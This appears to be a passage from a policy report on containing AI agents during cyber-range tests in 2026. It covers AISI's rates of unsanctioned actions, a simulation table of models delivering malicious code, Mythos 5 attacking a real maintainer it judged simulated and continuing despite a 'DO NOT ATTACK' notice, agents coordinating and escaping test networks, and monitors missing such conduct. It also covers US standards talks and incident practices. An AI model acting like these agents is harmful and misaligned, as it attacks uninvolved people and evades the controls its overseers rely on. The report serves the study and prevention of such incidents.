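### How far the 8% rate carries

Ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, included unsanctioned actions. Because the sample is small, the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 4.5% to 14% (Wilson interval). If AISI did 1,000 runs with the same mix of models, the best estimate would be 82 with unsanctioned actions, and anything from 45 to 144 would be plausible. An organisation planning a series of that size would have to expect some unsanctioned actions even at the low end of the range.

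The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that the runs are independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them. Testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a closed range, so one agent's misconduct can make a later agent's more likely.

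The 8% also averages over models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. The other five models took none in 44 runs, though that is too few runs to rule out a rate of up to 8%. At these rates, a thousand runs with Mythos 5 alone would include about 210 with unsanctioned actions, while a thousand with the other five might include hardly any.

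The faulty prompt in some runs probably made misconduct more likely, although some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. The 8% figure comes from a particular mixture of models, prompts and ranges in one week of July, so it is not the rate at which AI agents in general attack strangers.

Anthropic's review of tests with possible internet access had found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The two figures are hard to compare because AISI also counted much less serious actions and its task was unusually difficult.

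### The same attack in simulation

In September 2026 AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt similar attacks, this time without connecting it to the internet. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes outside simulations in which the model created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and carried on without getting it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

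*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's simulation, which uses 100 software-generated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and an in-scope target. The model being tested starts with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as an agent would in the middle of a long run. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, makes up a plausible reply to each command. No command is carried out, so a model that "publishes" malware has only produced text.

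They ran eight models through these scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope.

| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

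Mythos 5's rate is far higher in the simulation than in the live runs, even though the simulation counts only a late stage of the attack. The simulated scenarios put the model in a tempting position from the start, so the difference is further evidence that a rate measured in one set-up won't hold in another.

The two zeros also have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because, according to its reasoning, an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The reasons GPT-5.5 gave were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well attack if someone made the attack easier.

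### The argument over isolation

For a generation, technology companies have isolated the sandboxes in which they run dangerous software, so that malware can't damage other computers. Some AI testers now want to relax this practice. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal, quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, who thinks certain models may need controlled access to the internet. He argues that to measure what a model can do, testers have to "get them as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

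A test isolated from the internet may understate a model's ability, because a real attacker can look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, download a tool or research a company's staff. It can also overstate that ability if, for example, every machine the model can reach is part of the test and the model never has to work out which ones matter.

But recent results only modestly support this argument. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access, so isolation did not hide that ability. Internet access can also make the measurement less reliable, because it gives an agent more ways to reach the flag without doing the intended work. AISI warns that a model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks.

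Internet access seems most valuable for testing skills that depend on the outside world, such as finding out about an organisation's employees and deceiving them. These tests are also the most likely to harm outsiders. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Bloomberg that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage is done. That is true of past incidents, but it is a poor reason to expose more people. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne noted in the same article that there may be victims nobody knows about.

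AISI has moved towards isolating its tests from the internet. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. It will require testers to justify internet access each time.

### Whether models recognise a test

Another argument for realism is that a model may act differently if it detects that it is in a test, which could bias the results in either direction. It may attack freely if it judges that its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave unusually well if it picks up signs that someone is checking its conduct.

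Both seem to happen. In the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Astra's attack rate on a real network might therefore be below 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks broke the task's rules either way. That is a fair point about Astra's obedience, but it doesn't show how Astra would treat real people.

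The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop in attacks is due to better conduct and how much to better detection of tests. Models also suspect they are being tested outside hacking exercises. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about matters such as resisting shutdown, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

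The July incident is evidence against the idea that only a live test can show how a model really behaves, because Mythos 5 was on the real internet, dealing with a real person, and reasoned that he was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how firmly the model held this belief. They replayed the worst run many times from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, using simulated replies. Before each replay, they edited the summary of earlier work that the agent was continuing from, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was an uninvolved human and that the internet was real.

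When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it kept attacking in all 25 replays with the full 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It gave a lot of weight to a file in his project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers have such a file. It also argued that a real exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. These mistakes always favoured continuing the attack, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues call them "motivated reasoning".

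These experiments warrant caution because the replays were simulated and the evidence about motives comes from the model's own words. Some of the results also depend on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they answered and how they behaved. AISI was also investigating its own incident, and the paper examines the model's part in it but leaves AISI's security failures to other work.

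Still, the replays weaken the case for live tests considerably. If a model can wrongly conclude that a real person is fake, testing it on real people does not guarantee a more accurate picture of how it would act towards them. In the original run, the automatic summaries called real people "personas", which presented the agent's early guess back to it as established fact. Testers could easily guard against this by having their software restate the scope every time it condenses the record.

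### Between open and closed networks

Testers have several options between open internet access and complete isolation, including a simulated internet. In AISI's version, a model invents every reply. This is safe and makes the scenario easy to vary, but capable agents look for flaws in the simulation. Some checked whether websites' security certificates were genuine, and in one run Mythos 5 concluded that the GitHub it was using was fake. Testers also can't tell from invented replies whether an attack would have worked, so this design is much better for testing how agents behave than what they can do.

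Testers could instead build working servers inside the range, with their own code-sharing site, mail service and fictional users. These servers would run the agent's commands, so an attack would succeed only if it worked on them. This takes far more work, and an agent that knows GitHub well could still notice that the certificate or the content is wrong. An agent that recognises the range still has to break into it, so this may be acceptable in a test of ability if the agent doesn't hold back on purpose.

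Copied websites are a simpler option. Before the run, testers copy software packages, manuals and lists of known flaws to a server that the agent can reach. AISI opened the internet in July for downloading tools, and copies would meet that need. They also let testers leave out published solutions to the challenge. However, testers have to guess which files the agent will need, and a bad guess may lower its score. They could log the requests that fail and add the missing files before the next run. Copied websites look like the best default for most range tests.

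A monitored gateway allows some live access by routing all the agent's traffic through one machine, which checks each address against an allowlist and records what it lets through. In July such a gateway could have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used to send files to strangers. But it might not have stopped the attack on the open-source project. Many hacking tools are on GitHub, so a tester would quite likely have put GitHub on the allowlist, and the agent could then have used the same address to submit its malware.

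The gateway would therefore have to filter requests by action as well as address, letting an agent download a file but not open an account or post a message. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway would have to decrypt each request to do this. Even then it would need careful rules, because an agent can sometimes attack a badly built website just by requesting a page.

Someone also has to monitor the gateway. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that testers keep network records and transcripts good enough to reveal a breach of scope promptly. The network records may be more reliable than the transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate. A gateway that blocks all posting does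 so regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The gateway is itself software that an agent can attack. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a service with a similar role, which *AI Safety* (2026) identifies as Artifactory. A server of copied websites would have the same weakness if it stayed connected to the internet to fetch new files. Testers can avoid this by loading all the files and disconnecting the server before the agent starts.

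## What developers and the US government have discussed

By early December 2026, nobody had published an agreed standard for running cyber drills with AI agents. AISI, OpenAI and Irregular had each changed their procedures after July, and developers had been discussing AI testing with US officials since the spring. Reports of these discussions use the word "standards" for two subjects. One is what to measure before a company releases a model: which hacking tests it should face, what result counts as dangerous and who gets early access. The other is how to keep a test from harming outsiders, since even one that measures hacking ability well can break into their servers. Doing so means isolating networks, watching the agents, stopping them and warning anyone they reach.

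As far as the public record shows, the government's talks with developers were almost entirely about measurement until October, when they turned to reporting incidents. Most of the known work on running tests safely has happened outside these talks, at testing firms and in a technical group at NIST, the US standards institute.

### CAISI's agreements and the June order

The Trump administration at first removed AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome. It reconsidered after Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models, then announced that it would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cyber risks before release, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Officials from across the government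 could take part, in classified settings if necessary. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, welcomed the plan and wrote that companies could not do national security evaluations alone.

The agreements concern measurement, but NIST did not specify in its press release about them which testing standards CAISI would use. The release later disappeared from NIST's website. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would have to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

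The next step was an executive order. The White House invited top AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days.

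The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and others. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early to protect critical infrastructure.

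Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the trusted partners get a model, though some reports describe them as a period before its release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 April. The public might not get it until months later.

The order requires safeguards to keep the models that developers hand over from being stolen or leaked. These cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and the risk from insiders. The order contains no rules for running a test, and the safeguards do not cover the risk a model poses to outsiders during one.

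The 30-day window would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no release date to count back from. OpenAI could have asked the NSA to classify the model during development, but the order sets no test conditions for models with that classification.

One part of the order is more relevant to drills because it creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that "coordinates and deconflicts" scanning for software vulnerabilities. Companies and agencies that scan the same programs could use it to avoid mistaking one another for attackers. A similar service for AI tests would have helped Hugging Face in July, but the order limits the clearinghouse to finding and fixing flaws. Some commentators also doubt that the Treasury should lead this work, since neither AI nor cybersecurity is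 among its main areas of expertise, according to the law-firm analysis in Mondaq (2026).

### The framework of August

The public learned details of the framework mainly through the press. On 1 July, the *Financial Times* reported that the government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies for the release of new models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The standards were to set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access. The announcement took a month, though it had been possible within a week.

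On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had also not disclosed the framework document or said when companies would start using it.

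The administration planned to discuss the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the White House on 4 August. Bloomberg reported this from anonymous sources, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. The White House has since confirmed that it discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor. An OpenAI spokesperson said on the record that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models.

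By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, which made the meeting more urgent. Trump had already ordered the framework in June, before the public knew of any of the break-ins. Officials have revealed little about its contents, and what they have revealed concerns measuring how well a model can hack. The unpublished document may also say how to contain the model during testing. If it doesn't, the framework could add to the danger, because it gives developers and agencies a reason to run more hacking tests on the strongest models.

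The White House's vetting would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software, *Politico* reported, citing people familiar with the matter. This may be a reasonable way to decide which releases deserve government attention, but it would be a poor way to decide which drills need containment, because the models that Irregular tested got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic flaws. A model well below the government's threshold could do the same if someone left its test machine online.

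### Work on running tests safely

Irregular has made the most direct public statement about standards for cyber drills. In August, it told Bloomberg that it was working with others in the cybersecurity industry to develop new standards, according to Claims Journal. The company named no partners and released no draft.

Irregular is well placed to help write such a standard because it has run a very large number of these tests and knows how one of its own scenarios failed. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because its customers expect results within days and a rule requiring an independent check of the network before each run would slow it down. Its chief executive favours controlled internet access for some tests, while AISI is moving towards isolation. Organisations that could become victims, such as hosting companies and maintainers of open-source software, would probably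 have different views on both network checks and internet access, so they should take part in the drafting.

The Frontier Model Forum has been less directly involved. Its executive director testified about its work to a House subcommittee on 4 June in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. The Forum also publishes guidance on security practices and contributes to formal standards, but it has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to advocate specific laws.

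He spoke a month before the attack on Hugging Face and proposed no rules for drills. He asked for harder cyber tests because many models now score so highly on the public ones that the results are not very informative. He wanted the new tests to reflect realistic threats, including how an attacker exploits a flaw and then keeps a foothold in the network. This is good advice about measurement, but it makes containment more important, since an agent that is good at keeping a foothold may also be hard to remove from a system it was never meant to enter.

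Meserole's advice on securing AI agents is also useful for containment. He separates the model and its harness, which fail in ways that are hard to predict, from the computing environment and the agent's tools, where engineers can set firm limits. For a drill, this means enforcing the scope mainly through the network. He also argues that advanced AI does not require entirely new security practices, and the 2026 break-ins mostly support him. An ordinary check of outgoing connections would have caught Irregular's error. The exception is OpenAI's case, in which the agents coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered.

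Developers could use the Forum's agreement to warn one another. Models from four of its members broke into real organisations. If one of these members had found the open connection at Irregular in April, warning the other three might have prevented some of the later break-ins. It is unclear whether a badly configured test counts as a vulnerability or a threat under the agreement, though the members could easily add it. The larger gap is that Irregular, AISI and xAI are not members. Competitors also need to know what they can tell one another under antitrust law, and Meserole asked for clear guidance on this.

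These discussions also take place at NIST, which held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May. Its industry consortium has a group, Task Group 8, that works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Members of the group commented on the ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains these practices, is the closest thing to a government text on running drills safely, but it is guidance and does not bind developers.

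Congress has shown more interest in other kinds of standard. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill, introduced on 22 October, that would have NIST develop voluntary standards for stopping outsiders from copying a model's abilities and for using AI in cyber defence. Neither subject covers how to run a test. The bill would also give NIST up to a year to publish the standards after developing them, which is a long time when a test can go from unsolved to solved in months.

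### The task force and incident reporting

In October, after Anthropic disclosed another test that had gone wrong, the talks turned to incidents. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Rules that covered only cyber drills would not have applied, because this was not a hacking test.

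Trump had just created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, and commissioned the president's council of science advisers to write a report on AI risks. One of the report's three areas is "model control and accountability", which could include how tests are conducted.

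The task force also set up a committee on reporting and response under Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief. His job includes developing ways for AI companies to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Other committees deal with critical infrastructure and with law enforcement. The task force has 120 days, so its recommendations should arrive in February 2027.

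At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to an administration statement reported by CNA. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical industries to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The statement did not include draft standards, a deadline or a definition of an incident.

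A reporting standard would cover an important part of a drill, but only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Anthropic took about three months to discover its first break-in, and a duty to report immediately would have made no difference until then. Such a duty would help much more if it came with a requirement to watch the network during the test. Google's seven weeks of silence are the best argument for a reporting duty even without that requirement.

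The task force's work overlaps with an accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in late September. They promised internal controls to track what their models can do, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams responsible. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported new talks on carrying out the accord. The companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. According to the White House, they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping their promises. Auditors could check how a company isolates and monitors its drills if they had a standard to audit against.

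### The law on sharing cyber threats

Companies in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 when they warn one another about attacks. It protects them from some kinds of liability when they share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. After a drill goes wrong, a tester may need to send several companies the addresses its agents used, the files they left behind and the flaws they exploited. The law makes it easier for lawyers to approve this. A victim could presumably still sue over the break-in itself, since the law protects the sharing of information.

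Congress has extended the cyber information-sharing law only until 11 December 2026. The House passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The provision would also add a legal definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. In July, the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the bill.

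In early December, it was still unclear whether Congress would extend the 2015 law. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a large bill that would fund the government and possibly include the defence bill. The parties were still negotiating, partly over whether to cut off money for the war with Iran. Government funding and the 2015 law expire on the same day, so Congress has a strong reason to pass something, though not necessarily the ten-year extension.

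The table sorts the year's main talks and proposals by the evidence for them and by subject.

| Date in 2026 | Item | Evidence | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | CAISI's testing agreements | Official statement, later removed | What to measure |
| 2 June | Executive order | Published text | What to measure |
| 4 June | Frontier Model Forum's testimony | Published text | Measurement, information sharing and agent security |
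| 3 August | Completed testing framework | Official statement; text unpublished | What to measure, as far as known |
| 4 August | White House meeting | Anonymous reports; White House confirmed talks with two developers | What to measure, as far as known |
| August | Irregular's work on standards | Company statement | How to run tests |
| October | The agencies' ten practices | Published text | How to prevent and handle incidents |
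| 12 November | Task force meeting | Official statement | How to report incidents |
| December | Timetable for the September accord | Official statement | Company controls and audits |

### Should the benchmarks be secret?

The June order classifies the government's benchmarking process, and the White House does not plan to publish the details of the August framework. AI safety advocates object that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests to check cars. They argue that the public has little reason to trust that the government can evaluate the models if nobody outside can examine the process. Lynch had raised a similar point about CAISI's agreements in the spring.

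A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy. He argues that the tests mainly give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could help it both attack and defend, and that any country would want to keep that knowledge private. He also doubts there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He compares the situation to aviation in the 1920s, when making flight safe still required decades of regulation and research.

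The case for secrecy is partly sound. A detailed list of the attacks a model can carry out might help an attacker, and a developer could train its model on published test questions. In July, NIST started a programme that evaluates models on data it withholds from their developers. But the columnist's second argument is in tension with his first, because the government would not reveal much by publishing a process that has little in it yet.

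None of this justifies secrecy about how the government runs its tests. Publishing a rule that every test network must have a named person who can stop the agents would reveal nothing about a model's abilities or the targets. AISI has publicly described its cyber ranges and its own security failures, and it still gets early access to models. The US agencies could keep their tasks and scores classified but publish their rules on isolation, monitoring and notification. A company that finds a strange agent on its servers would then know what to expect from the testers and whom to contact.

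### Voluntary, industry-run or binding

The June order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new AI models. But according to Mondaq's analysis, participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks reputational damage and extra scrutiny on national security grounds. Later in June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic not to give foreigners access to its two strongest models because it feared users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and made changes to satisfy the government. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI and Anthropic both resented what they saw as inconsistent reviews and hoped the August framework would make them more predictable. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers also criticised the administration's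 "ad-hoc" strategy that month.

Competition gives OpenAI another reason to want common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Under the standards it proposes, a developer that passed a certain capability threshold would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more capable models. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not cover how drills are conducted, but the argument about competition applies to them too, because a company that checks its network before every test and stops for each serious alarm will get its results later than one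 that doesn't.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, Bloomberg reported. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has made a similar proposal. It was unclear in August whether Bessent's plan would become part of implementing the June order.

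An industry-run body could write detailed rules for drills faster than Congress and employ people who know how the tests work. FINRA is an awkward precedent because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, so a close copy would not be voluntary. It also oversees thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. In such a small group, everyone would know which competitor a new rule was aimed at, and a few members could block it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, accepts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work but thinks it needs government involvement.

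Others want legal duties, mostly to disclose information. Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason for the task force to consider mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Mandatory reporting would not contradict the June order, which rules out only licensing and similar requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Such disclosure would tell the government more about AI development but would not by itself make a hacking test safer.

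Existing laws require some reporting, with mixed results. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that current laws do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents or that others learn from them. A reporting threshold is too high for cyber drills if agents can take over another company's production servers without triggering it.

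Binding rules can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had complained about the cost, the scope and the overlap with other reporting duties. A reporting law for AI tests would face the same complaints, so even its supporters need a voluntary standard for the drills developers are running now.

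## The US agencies' ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes where companies test their models. The practices address most of what went wrong that summer, including open internet connections and agents that secretly coordinated. They are much vaguer about how fast anyone has to act and how an outsider could check that a company follows them.

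CAISSI (NIST's testing centre, formerly called CAISI), the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA wrote the practices. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI drew partly on its own experience of running secure tests. MeriTalk reports that members of Task Group 8 commented on the text, and that NIST wants the group to bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. So the comments probably came mostly from companies that would have to follow the practices, and less from those that a stray agent might attack.

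NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. These include developers and testing firms such as Irregular. CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices therefore cover models that a developer never means to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

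No law obliges anyone to follow the document, and the agencies do not offer it as legal or compliance guidance. But Frances Green, a lawyer who takes part in NIST's AI consortium, expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. In National Law Review, she predicts that its definitions will shape contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. That seems likely, because if an agent damaged a company's servers, the company could ask in court why the tester ignored the advice of three agencies. The NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, although many of the practices make little sense for some organisations, such as a law firm with a chatbot.

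### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or to keep people in charge. An event can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

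An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from an AI system. The attack on Hugging Face was both. The visa applications that Anthropic's models filed on a real government website were only a control incident, because the models contacted an outside party without permission but did not compromise its systems.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to send its files to a stranger, and it obeys. The agencies count this as an instructed action, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident, though it could still cause a cybersecurity incident. The rule makes sense when a human attacker planted the text, but less clearly when another agent did. In OpenAI's test, one agent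 sent hundreds of assignments to others. If that agent was an adversarial source, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were following instructions, and their actions would not count as uninstructed. The sensible solution is to judge the agents as a group, which the words "one or more" allow, but the definition does not settle the point.

An agent that mistakes a real company for its target is also a difficult case. Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name, so a lawyer could argue that it followed its orders. These break-ins should still count as control incidents, because nobody had directed the model to the real company's servers and the exercise was implicitly limited to the simulation. The agencies also give exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of a control incident.

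The answer changes if an engineer types the wrong address into the list of permitted targets. An agent that attacks a stranger's system at that address has followed its instructions, so there is no control incident, even though the stranger's loss is the same. An organiser who wants to learn from accidents should record both kinds.

The definition is easiest to apply when an agent knowingly leaves its scope. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and did it anyway, which is uninstructed on any reading. The definition does not require such knowledge, which is useful because AISI could not establish when its own agents had understood that their actions were real. The word "significant" is harder to apply. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies without permission. Testers could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant,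 and the agencies have left a common severity score to future work.

The NSA's press release describes control incidents differently from the joint document, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Read literally, that description would exclude an agent that disables its monitor but affects nothing outside the laboratory. The joint document includes that case, so testers should use its definition.

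Near-misses can be hard to count. When a machine that should be offline has an open connection, every run on it is arguably a near-miss, even if the agent never tries to leave. A tester could report thousands of near-misses or one faulty setting. A report of one faulty setting would be easier to use, provided it also gave the number of runs.

### Preparing the test and the people

Practice 1 concerns technical controls. An organiser gives each agent access only to the information, systems and tools it needs, so that an agent that goes astray can do less damage. Where possible, the organiser also uses each machine only once and restricts communication between agents to intended channels. These measures guard against coordination like that on the message board at OpenAI. They would have helped less in AISI's test, because one agent left its messages and account details on GitHub, where replacing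 AISI's machines would not have removed them.

The agencies recommend a strict network allowlist "where possible" and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. A tester who wants a realistic attack can claim that an allowlist was not possible, and the clause does not require a written justification.

The organiser must also tell the agents clearly what is in scope and what the restrictions are. AISI had left out important prohibitions, and Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was offline, so somebody should check the prompt against the actual network before the run.

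Another clause covers persistence, meaning ways for an agent to keep running or return after someone has shut it out. The agencies are especially concerned about agents that copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. Closing the sandbox would not stop an agent that had already copied itself to another machine.

An organiser also needs a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, software that enforces it automatically, and a way to stop agents "rapidly". The text gives no time limit for stopping them. OpenAI has published a target for how quickly it alerts its own staff, and a common standard could at least have required every tester to publish one.

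For designers, the most useful clause may be the advice that organisers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. An engineer who accepts this will treat a small fault in a test network as a possible way for an agent to escape. OpenAI's responders seem not to have done so.

The agencies want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They would allow AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. Johnson reads this as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI, but the sentence he quotes only restricts the use of AI as an attacker and does not mention monitors.

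Practice 2 prepares the organisation, starting with criteria for recognising incidents and near-misses and scoring their severity, so that the person on call does not have to make them up on the spot. Such criteria might have changed OpenAI's decision to let the run continue after the June alarm. The organiser should also provide a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which would have helped Hugging Face when it found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

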